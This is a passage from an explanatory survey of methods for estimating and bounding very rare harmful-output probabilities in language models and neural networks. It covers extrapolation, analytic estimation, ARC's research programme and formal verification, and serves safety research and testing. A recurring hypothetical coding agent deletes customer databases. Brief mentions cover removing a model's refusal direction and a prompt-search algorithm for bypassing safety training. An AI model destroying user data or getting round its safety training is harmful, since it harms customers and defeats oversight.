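Angell and colleagues make a more cautious forecast. They estimate each test query's probability of a harmful reply with importance sampling, then find the share of queries, F(τ), whose probability is at or below a threshold τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

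1 - F(τ)^n.

If 1 in 1,000 test queries has more than a 10% chance of drawing a harmful reply, the chance that at least one such query appears among 1,000 new ones is 63%. This calculation assumes only that the new queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the test queries, and nothing about the shape of the tail.

They tried this on 7,725 queries, made by rewording each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. Estimates from a random 30% of the queries (the test set) predicted the risk on the other 70% (the deployment set) well at a range of thresholds. This was an easy test, because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times the size of the test set. Rewordings of the same request also appeared in both sets, so few of the deployment queries were unlike those in the test set.

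Without a curve, the method can't forecast anything worse than the worst query in the test. Above that threshold F(τ) is 1, so the predicted risk is zero for any number of new queries. Its importance sampling estimates are more useful for fitting a line because they cover whole replies, not just one fixed sentence. Parulekar and Liu suggest using estimates from their splitting method in the same forecasts.

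### Mixing in a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate across models instead of queries. Developers often have a less safe version of a model, in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which somebody had removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. At each token, both models produce logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The method, Logit Path Extrapolation, mixes them:

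mixed logits = α × original + (1-α) × less safe.

The mixture is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. For each harmful request, the method starts at α = 0.95 and moves toward the less safe model in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts per step, until the mixture complies at least half the time. It then moves back toward the original with 13 to 100 rollouts per step, stopping when none comply. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends that line to α = 1. If the mixture complies in 10% of rollouts at α = 0.7 and 1% at α = 0.8, the line gives an estimated compliance rate of 10^-4 for the original model.

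The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the rate keeps falling in a straight line all the way to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri found that the line was nearly straight when the rate was below 50%, but they have no theory that implies it must be, and they warn that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Researchers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, that the original model had not complied with in any of 100 rollouts. They measured how well the method separated requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts from those that drew none. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. The method did as well as random sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

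AUROC measures how well the method ranks requests by risk. Making every probability a thousand times too high would not change it, so the 30-fold saving applies to finding the riskier requests and does not show that the probabilities are accurate. The researchers ran 100,000 rollouts per request, so they had no reliable values below about 10^-5 to compare with. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model itself as the proposal, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned their proposal to stay closer to the original model.

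### Forecasts for the coding agent

The coding agent's operator needs the average probability of a loss over all situations, and the worst situation matters only through its effect on that average. In the worked example, averaging over the fitted line gives a probability of about 10^-11 per action, a hundredth of the target. An error of a third in the slope changes this estimate by less than a factor of three, because most of the risk comes from situations common enough to appear in the test.

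A slightly different test result would make the answer much less secure. Suppose the highest of the 1,000 probabilities were 10^-8 and the tenth-highest were still 10^-10. The estimated average would be about 7 × 10^-10, just within the target of 10^-9, but 98% of it would come from situations rarer than one in 1,000. If the true slope were a third steeper, the true average would be 4 × 10^-9 and customers would lose four databases a year. An error of that size is normal for a line fitted to ten points, and it would have led the operator to release an unacceptable agent.

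A hidden group of bad situations could cause far more damage. If the agent always destroys data in one situation in a million, it will do so a thousand times a year. A test of 1,000 situations has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one of these, and the scores on the other situations may not reveal the problem. To show with 95% confidence that such situations make up less than 10^-9 of the total, the operator would need to test about 3 billion situations, as many as random sampling requires.

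Measuring the individual probabilities is also difficult. One run of the network gives the probability of a particular delete command, but the agent can destroy data with many different commands and scripts. Measuring a probability near 10^-9 by sampling the agent's actions would take billions of trials for each situation.

Logit Path Extrapolation avoids this, because the operator could run the mixed agent on randomly chosen tasks and count deletions of any kind. But with 100 rollouts per mixture, the lowest rate the operator can measure is about 1%. The operator would have to extend the line seven more orders of magnitude to reach 10^-9, and a 20% error in its slope would change the estimate by a factor of 25 in either direction. The operator would also need a version of the agent that often destroys data. Removing refusals might not produce one, since an agent that mistakes a live database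 for a test copy has no reason to refuse.

Extrapolating from even a suitable version could miss part of the risk. Suppose a confusing file name causes both versions to make a deletion once in ten million actions. These deletions would be undetectable among the far more common ones in the mixtures, and a line extrapolated to 10^-9 would underestimate the rate by a factor of 100.

None of these methods could therefore justify releasing the agent at a target of 10^-9, but they could help the operator decide what to test. A forecast of 10^-6 would be a reason to spend $30,000 testing 3 million random actions, which would probably reveal a deletion if the forecast were right. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts during deployment. An operator who expands access in stages could refit the line at each stage and extrapolate only one order of magnitude ahead. In the worked example,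 an error of a third in the slope would then change the forecast for the worst situation by only a factor of two.

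## Estimating the probability from the network itself

Random sampling, importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation all require running the model and counting failures or events on the way to failure. An analytic estimate instead comes from the network's weights or from a model of its activations. It can give a probability for an event that nobody has seen, even one that no search could find.

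### Multiplying separate conditions

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a simple example of how knowing a system's structure can replace samples. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when an output meets three conditions at once. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, and that each holds for one output in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

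10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

Random sampling would need about 10^18 outputs to find one catastrophe. Testers who know about the three conditions can measure each separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

The figure of 3 million is only a rough guide. With a million samples per condition, there is a three in four chance that at least one condition never appears, which would make the estimated product zero. For a relative standard error of 10%, testers would need to see each condition about 300 times, which takes 900 million samples in total, compared with 10^20 for random sampling.

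Splitting also multiplies probabilities, but it measures each step among trials that have already passed the earlier ones. In ARC's example, by contrast, testers never have to see two conditions hold together. This reduces the testing needed, but it also means the measurements can't show whether the conditions are related.

Suppose one input in 100 million is unusual, and each condition holds on half of the unusual inputs. All three then hold together on an eighth of them, so the probability of a catastrophe is at least 1.25 × 10^-9. That is more than a billion times the product, and it exceeds the coding agent's target of 10^-9 per action. Yet the unusual inputs raise the frequency of each condition by only half a percent, and testers would need about 600 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing even two of the conditions together.

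Sometimes the connection is visible in the system itself. ARC describes a circuit that outputs 1 when "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" are both true. If each input is true half the time, each part is true a quarter of the time, and multiplying gives 1/16. But reading the circuit shows that x2 appears in both parts, so only three inputs need to be true, and the correct probability is 1/8.

ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks, using an algorithm that would take an explanation of the network as input and calculate the probability. ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanation, which would be written in a formal language and could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand.

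### Four methods on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared analytic estimates with importance sampling on the benchmark that Parulekar and Liu later reused. The event being estimated is that a model's top choice for the next token is a particular target token. The three models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. Hilton's talk *Low Probability Estimation* gives their size as roughly a million parameters. For each input distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

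The inputs in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* were simple. They included random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Within each distribution, each token was chosen independently of the others.

Each method had a computing budget of about 65,000 model runs. With that budget, random sampling would find a token with a probability of 10^-5 about half the time, and one with a probability of 10^-9 only once in 15,000 attempts.

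Two of the methods used importance sampling, changing the distribution of inputs but not the model. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples an input token more often the more it tends to raise the target's logit. ITGIS calculates this effect from the gradient, which measures how the logit would respond to a small change in the input. Because it chooses each token independently, it can't favor combinations. For example, if the target has the highest logit only when the last two input tokens match, no single token helps by itself.

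Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can favor combinations of tokens because it scores the whole input. It starts from one input and repeatedly replaces a single token, moving more often toward inputs that give the target a high logit. It proposes replacements the same way as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations matter more in larger models.

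The other two methods model the network's activations. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates the chance that the gap closes. If the gap averages 12 points with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of zero is six standard deviations below the mean, which gives a probability of about 10^-9. As with GA-AMLS, the estimate depends on the far tail of a fitted curve, where there are no data.

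### Quadratic logit decomposition

The fourth method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), replaces the fitted curve with recombined pieces of real activations:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final-layer vector from each run, just before the model turns it into logits.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model choose the target token, and take its direction. If the activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the likeliest way for the target to win.
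4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction, a, and the remainder, b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different runs, to make n² artificial vectors.
6. Calculate the share of artificial vectors for which the target has the highest logit.

With 65,536 runs, step 5 produces about 4.3 billion vectors, so the smallest estimate above zero is 2.3 × 10^-10. QLD doesn't have to build them all. For each b, it calculates which values of a would make the target win, then uses a sorted list to count how many of the recorded values qualify. The time this takes grows only slightly faster than n.

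Suppose the target wins only when a has one of its most extreme values and b has an equally rare value, each of which occurs once in 10,000 runs. The 65,536 runs will contain six or seven of each value, but almost certainly no run with both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 winning pairs out of 4.3 billion, or a probability of 10^-8.

This works only if a and b are independent, but step 2 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If some inputs make both parts extreme at once, QLD does not account for this dependence. The method also requires the two parts to contribute about equally to the target's success. If the target needed a value of a that occurs once in 100 million runs, the recorded values would almost certainly not include one, and the estimate would be zero.

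Wu and Hilton found that both importance sampling methods beat QLD and that QLD beat GLD. GLD did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen probability, which is about how random sampling would score. QLD's accuracy leveled off as n grew, probably because it falsely assumes independence, so more computing time would not have closed the gap between QLD and importance sampling.

The ranking also depends on the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. When Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, QLD did better than both importance sampling methods.

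Trying QLD on the coding agent would cost an operator $655 for 65,536 runs at one cent each, and the method could return an estimate below the target of 10^-9. But the estimate would be for a single event, such as the agent's top choice at one point being the first token of a particular delete command, and the agent has other ways to delete data. Customers' requests are also much less uniform than random tokens, so there are more ways for a and b to be dependent.

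ARC acknowledges that a single token is an unrealistic event, since a developer worried about one could block it. It suggests that more complicated behavior can still be defined formally. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that a second model, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its reply with "yes". An analytic estimate would then have to cover both models' networks.

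Despite these results, ARC prefers analytic methods because some events stay rare under any proposal distribution. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to steer it toward a chosen output, so importance sampling and splitting don't help. But treating the output as random gives a probability of 2^-40, or about 10^-12, that it begins with 40 zeros.

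### Following a distribution through the layers

QLD looks only at the final layer. A more thorough method would start with the distribution of inputs and work out how each layer changes it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler than transformers. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton.)

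Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights, where n is the network's width. It then applies an activation function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In this study the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the aim is to calculate the average output of one particular network without running it.

The method, cumulant propagation, describes the numbers at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages. Second-order cumulants are the variances, which measure how much each number varies, and the covariances, which measure how much each pair varies together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness in single numbers and connections among groups of three. In a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution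 is from normal.

The inputs have averages of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0. Simple algebra gives the exact cumulants after multiplying by the weights. The effect of the activation function is harder to calculate. If a number is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before ReLU, its average after ReLU is 0.399 and its variance is 0.341. If two such numbers have a covariance of 0.1 before ReLU, the simplest version of the method multiplies that by a half for each number, which gives a covariance of 0.025 after ReLU. The exact value is 0.0258. The method then repeats the process with the updated cumulants at each layer until it reaches the output.

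Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. If K is the highest order tracked, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width. The method suits wide networks because each number in a layer is a sum of many small contributions, which makes its distribution close to normal.

Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches an average squared error of about ε² in a time of O(n/ε²), which means that the time grows no faster than n/ε². Random sampling takes O(n²/ε²). Apart from constant factors, the analytic method is therefore n times faster. The proof has several conditions:

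- The weights are random and independent.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows without limit.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU.
- The squared error ε² is no larger than about 1/n², though it may not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. The table compares the method with random sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations.

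| Hidden layers | Result for the best versions |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The method's errors build up from layer to layer, while the error of random sampling doesn't depend on depth. The method also did badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the method was often slower than sampling on real hardware, even when it used fewer operations, because nobody had made a serious effort to optimize the code.

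### Rare events in random networks

To estimate the probability of a rare event, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, and tracked cumulants up to the third order. They gave random sampling about as much computing as cumulant tracking, which allowed 5,695 runs.

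Random sampling with N runs is of little use for estimating probabilities far below 1/N. Here, 1/N is 1.8 × 10^-4. For a probability a hundredth as large, 1.8 × 10^-6, random sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, while cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Random sampling would have needed about 6.3 million runs, or 1,100 times as much computing, to do as well.

Cumulant propagation's advantage shrank for rarer events. It outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to about 2 × 10^-8, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, but below that it was not much better than an estimate of zero. The error figures are averages over groups of networks with similar probabilities, so the error for one network could be larger.

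Two of the alternatives extrapolated from samples. One measured the average and variance of the final number and assumed a normal distribution, much as GLD does. The other also measured the third cumulant and did better, though not as well as calculating the cumulants from the weights. So the third cumulant helps estimate the tail, and calculating it from the weights is more accurate than measuring it from a few thousand samples.

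If the same ratio held for larger budgets, estimating a probability of 10^-9 to within 30% would take as much computing as 10 million runs, instead of 11 billion. At the coding agent's price of one cent per run, the cost would fall from $110 million to $100,000. But Wu and colleagues reported results for rare events at only one budget, and an agent is a very different kind of network.

They did not compare the method with importance sampling or splitting on these events either. Both might do well, because the inputs are simple and the final number rises gradually toward the threshold. The experiment therefore shows that an analytic method can beat random sampling at estimating rare events, but not that it can beat the best sampling methods.

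Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, developers can also train a network to lower it. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a small network to imitate a random one, and it worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They hope such training could eventually teach a model to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in its training data.

### Why trained networks are harder

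All the networks in these experiments had random weights. A trained network can depend on relationships among many activations at once, and a method that tracks only low-order relationships can't detect those.

Suppose that ten activations are each +1 or -1 with equal probability, that a catastrophe occurs when all ten are +1, and that training has made their product always -1. Any nine of them behave as if they were independent, so every cumulant up to the ninth order is the same as it would be for independent activations. A method that uses only those cumulants would put the probability of a catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000, although a catastrophe is impossible. A layer with a width of 256 has about 2.8 million different third-order cumulants but 4 × 10^17 tenth-order ones, which is far too many to calculate, so the estimator would need a way to identify the ones that matter.

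ARC suspects that this could work if the estimator received "advice" pointing to the important high-order cumulants. A separate algorithm would update the advice after each training step. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random, and updating the advice is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Estimating one layer at a time can also miss relationships between layers. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network whose first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and stores the answer. The second layer calculates the same function again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. But an estimator that can't analyze the function will treat the answers as independent coin flips and estimate that they match half the time. To correct this,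 it would have to detect that both layers do the same calculation, which means considering the whole network together.

ARC has started its work on trained networks with a very simple case, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Ordinary cumulant propagation is unsuitable even for this case, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress but not a full solution. ARC's approach stores a summary of the trained function as advice, but ARC still needs a way to add up a very long series of terms quickly enough.

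### The matching sampling principle

ARC's reason for expecting to succeed with trained networks is a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. In its first form, the conjecture says that every type of network has an estimator, and every set of weights has a short explanation, for which three things are true:

- The estimator takes no longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is no larger than the error that random sampling would have with those runs.
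- It is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the term roughly means that an estimate must be based on a reason for the network's behavior instead of an assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all hundred inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. Random sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because nothing explains why the remaining inputs should also produce 1.

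The argument for the principle is that sampling ignores a network's structure, so an estimator that uses the structure should do at least as well. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits of input and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation suggests 50%. Random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Given an explanation that only the first ten bits affect the output, an estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

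The first form has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's revised version therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. The explanation is too short to list an answer for each context, so it has to contain information that helps with all of them.

Neither version guarantees that anyone can find the explanation. ARC adds a "train and explain" version, in which a second process monitors training and builds the explanation in about the same amount of time. This would roughly double the cost of training, an increase ARC considers small if it avoids a catastrophe. Hilton calls the principle a bold conjecture and says his group has not demonstrated it in realistic transformers.

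In 2026, ARC opened part of the problem to the public through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest run with AIcrowd that offers at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entrants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed computing budget, and must predict each neuron's average activation using samples, the weights or both. The first main phase, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, is a hard test for cumulant propagation because it used deeper networks than the warm-up round.

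*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), an entry in that phase, runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spaced so that averaging over them is more accurate than averaging over a random set. On 50 public test networks, its squared error was 2.7 times lower than the reference result for random sampling, and its score was 4.2 times better after adjusting for the computing it used.

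This is a better form of sampling rather than an analysis of the weights, and it would not help much with rare events. A fixed set of 10,000 inputs will usually contain no example of an event with a probability of one in a million. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves understanding of the problem, and say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. Success in the contest is only indirect evidence about catastrophic behavior, because the task is to estimate averages.

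### What the hardness argument rules out

Even with access to the network's weights, no known method can quickly calculate the probability of every possible event. ARC illustrates this with the 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x3 is false, or x4 is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula with 100 variables. The probability of a catastrophe on a random input is about 8 × 10^-31 if exactly one of the 2^100 possible inputs satisfies the formula, and zero if none does. An estimator that was always within a factor of two would have to return zero only when the probability was zero, so it would solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any input satisfies such a formula. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means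 a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Reasonable guesses are still possible. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a random input would satisfy a formula with C clauses with probability (7/8)^C. In ARC's example with three clauses and five variables, this estimate is 67%, and the exact probability is 62.5%.

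Accounting for patterns in the formula can improve the estimate. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses, always in the form "x is true". A random assignment sets it to true half the time, which satisfies all 20 clauses at once. Accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. ARC also describes ways to correct for a general excess of "true" over "false" in the clauses, and to combine the corrections for many variables.

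The simple guess is exactly right on average if somebody chose the formula at random, but it can be badly wrong if somebody chose it for a purpose. For a formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses, the guess is 1.6 × 10^-35, which is so small that a random formula of this size would almost certainly have no solution. But somebody could pick a secret solution first and then write 600 clauses that it satisfies, which would make the probability at least 8 × 10^-31, about 50,000 times the guess. At this size, a computer could find the solution from the finished formula, but no known method is fast for every large formula. Anyone who had watched the construction would know that a solution exists without searching for it.

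ARC relies on this difference when it replies that training must leave information about any dangerous behavior it creates. Training takes a practical amount of time, so an estimator that followed it could in principle use the same information. ARC therefore wants an estimate that uses all the information in the training process or the model, and accepts that the estimate may be wrong about facts that neither contains.

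An estimate made from the network itself isn't always a good guide to how often that particular model fails. ARC considers a function that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to return 0 on all of its N inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them. The sensible estimate of the probability that it returns 1 on a random input is 1/(2N). With a trillion inputs, that is 5 × 10^-13, while the true probability is either zero or 10^-12. The estimate reflects uncertainty about the function, so an operator who used such an estimate to decide on a release would be relying on a judgment about similar models rather than a measurement of this one.

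### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in the essay *Low Probability Estimation* that important information may be missing from the network. He imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, multiplying the three frequencies gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. Depending on how often the properties occur together, the true probability could be anything from zero to about 2 × 10^-4, which is 25 million times the product.

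The connection is a fact about people, so analyzing the weights won't reveal it unless the model has learned it. ARC answers that the estimator needs only the information the model has learned. Matolcsi considers that reasonable for detecting a model that plans to cause harm, since such a model must have some information about when it will have an opportunity. But he expects it to be little help with accidental misbehavior, because a model usually has no information about how often it will encounter situations that trigger the misbehavior.

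The coding agent's failures are mostly accidental. Suppose it deletes databases with misleading names, and the data is lost for good when the customer has no backup. Careless customers may be more likely both to choose misleading names and to skip backups. If so, an operator who multiplied the frequency of misleading names by the frequency of missing backups would underestimate the losses. The operator might be able to correct this mistake by studying customers' records, but not by studying the agent's weights.

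Matolcsi also doubts that the calculation is feasible. He asks how anyone would estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". Countless unlikely stories could end this way, and an analytic method would have to account for all of them. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

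This is a strong objection to calculating the probability from the weights, but a weaker one to estimating it in other ways. Yang and colleagues' Iterative Unalignment addresses a small version of the problem by estimating the chance that a certain word appears within 50 tokens. The method doesn't require a list of the routes to the word, though the retrained copy of the model may miss some of them. Hilton agrees that a practical analytic method would have to handle long outputs, random choices of tokens and calls to other programs, and says this sounds "scarily ambitious".

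When Matolcsi wrote, ARC's main experimental result was QLD, which had performed worse than importance sampling, and he saw little sign that analytic estimates worked at all. Later results for random MLPs partly address this doubt by showing that a method can calculate fairly small probabilities from the weights with far less computation than random sampling needs. They don't address his objection about feasibility, because the event is a single number crossing a threshold after a few layers, or his objection about correlations, because the inputs are independent by design and the estimator is given their exact distribution.

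## Proving an upper bound

To certify a system, an operator only needs to prove an upper bound on its failure probability that is below the target. If the coding agent's true failure probability is 10^-14 per action, a proven bound of 5 × 10^-10 is 50,000 times too high, but it still proves that the agent meets its target of 10^-9. A proven bound of 10^-3 would also be valid, but it is above the target and so couldn't be used to certify the agent.

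Researchers use the word "certification" for three different guarantees:

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Region proof | No input in a stated set causes the failure | The weights and a formal description of the set |
| Probability proof | The failure probability is at most u | The weights and a formal description of the input distribution |
| Statistical certificate | The failure probability is at most u, by a rule that is right in, say, 95% of repeated tests | Independent random trials |

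A region proof holds even if an attacker picks the worst input in the set, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the set. It becomes a probability proof if the operator can also show how rarely inputs outside the set occur. A statistical certificate is an upper confidence bound from random sampling, so it needs as many random samples as the rule of three implies.

### Passing ranges through a network

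The simplest way to prove something about a whole region is to replace each number in the network with a range. For example, a network might have two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1. One neuron computes x1 + x2, another computes x1 - x2, and each applies ReLU. The network outputs the sum of the two results. A failure is an output above 2.5, but the output never exceeds 2.

Each neuron's sum is between -2 and 2, so after ReLU it is between 0 and 2, and the output is between 0 and 4. That range includes failures, so it does not rule them out. It is too wide because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, but the first can reach 2 only if x2 is 1 and the second only if x2 is -1.

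Linear limits preserve this connection. For any y between -2 and 2, ReLU(y) is at most y/2 + 1. Adding this limit for the two neurons cancels x2 and gives

output ≤ x1 + 2,

which is at most 3. Failures now seem possible only where x1 is above 0.5, so a verifier can examine that part separately. There, each neuron's sum is between -0.5 and 2, a tighter line applies, and the output is at most 1.6x1 + 0.8, or 2.4. No input can therefore cause a failure.

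| Method | Proven maximum output |
|---|---|
| Ranges | 4 |
| Linear limits | 3 |
| Linear limits after one split | 2.5 |
| True maximum | 2 |

Splitting the inputs and tightening the limits on each part is called branch and bound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) extends it from proofs about regions of inputs to probabilities. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the network, because exact verification is as hard as exact estimation.

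Looseness also compounds with depth. If a network repeated the two sums above layer after layer, without ReLU, the overestimate would double every two layers, and after 20 layers the calculated range would be about 1,000 times too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports this effect when ranges replaced some linear limits to save memory. All the output bounds remained valid, but while those of a two-layer network hardly changed, those of a four-layer network moved by about 4 to 6, and those of a six-layer network by more than 700.

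### From limits to probabilities

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses linear limits on a network's output to prove upper bounds on its failure probability. A failure can happen only on inputs where the limit allows one, so the failure probability is at most the probability of those inputs. In the two-neuron example, if x1 is equally likely to be anywhere between -1 and 1, the limit x1 + 2 exceeds 2.5 a quarter of the time. The failure probability is therefore at most 25%, although it is actually zero.

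In a larger network, the limit is a weighted sum of many inputs. Suppose the inputs are independent and each varies symmetrically by at most ε around its average. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

p ≤ exp(-m²/(2s²)).

Here m is the margin, the distance from the average value of the limit to the point of failure, and s is the largest standard deviation the sum could have. The value of s is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

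If testers can prove only the mean and variance of a quantity, they have to use Chebyshev's inequality. Under this inequality, the chance that the quantity lands at least k standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k², whatever its distribution.

| What the testers know | Margin for 10^-4 | Margin for 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance (Chebyshev) | 100 standard deviations | 31,600 standard deviations |
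| Independent inputs with fixed ranges (Hoeffding) | 4.3 times s | 6.4 times s |
| Normal distribution, by assumption | 3.7 standard deviations | 6.0 standard deviations |

Chebyshev's inequality is so weak because it must hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance, including one that produces a value 31,600 standard deviations from the mean once in a billion trials. Suppose the coding agent deletes data whenever some internal score exceeds 10, and the operator has proved that the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score is normally distributed, the probability of a deletion is about 10^-23, but the operator has only proved that it is at most 1%, which allows up to ten million deletions a year. To get a tighter bound, the operator would have to prove more about the distribution. Cumulant propagation doesn't supply such proofs, because the means and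 variances it calculates are estimates.

Weng and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers with two to seven layers. They measured how much random noise they could add to an image and still prove that the chance of a changed answer was at most 10^-4. They compared this with the amount a region proof allowed. For networks with 1,024 neurons per layer that read handwritten digits, the probability proof allowed 76% more noise with two layers and 34% more with four. For a seven-layer network that classified color photographs, the gain was 11%.

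By their formula, tightening the bound from 10^-4 to 10^-9 requires only 1.5 times the margin. The main obstacles for a network like these are therefore the looseness of the linear limits and the assumption of independence, not the tail inequality. Independence is a reasonable assumption for noise in pixels but false for the words in a customer's request.

The formal conditions can also be easy to overlook. Weng and colleagues also tried normally distributed noise, which has no maximum size, and chose its spread so that 99.7% of it stayed inside the region where the linear limits hold. A strict proof would have to count the other 0.3% as possible failures, which is 30 times their target of 10^-4.

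### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Most work on verification still concerns region proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of the field. The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had two or three layers, and the task was to prove that changing each color value by up to 1/255 would not alter the answer.

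The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. It often runs out of time on harder problems. On six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust, it failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers also have bugs. The organizers counted one result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks with limited precision. An operator relying on a proof that p is below 10^-9 would need much more confidence in the verifier than this record supports. The organizers want verifiers to eventually output their proofs, which would let other programs check them.

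Language models are far larger than any of these networks, and their inputs don't form a small region around one image. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with prompt length. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them, which is impossible even for prompts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that verification is practical only for sets of prompts with a compact formal description, such as those that follow a fixed grammar.

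### Compact proofs

If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves its exact failure rate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs for transformers that have a single attention layer and pick the largest of K numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, checking every input would take about 17 million runs.

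A compact proof starts instead from an explanation of how the network does the task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a worst-case bound on accuracy. Shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds, but a better explanation improves this tradeoff. Gross and colleagues found that understanding more of the mechanism let them write more efficient proofs, and that explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter bounds.

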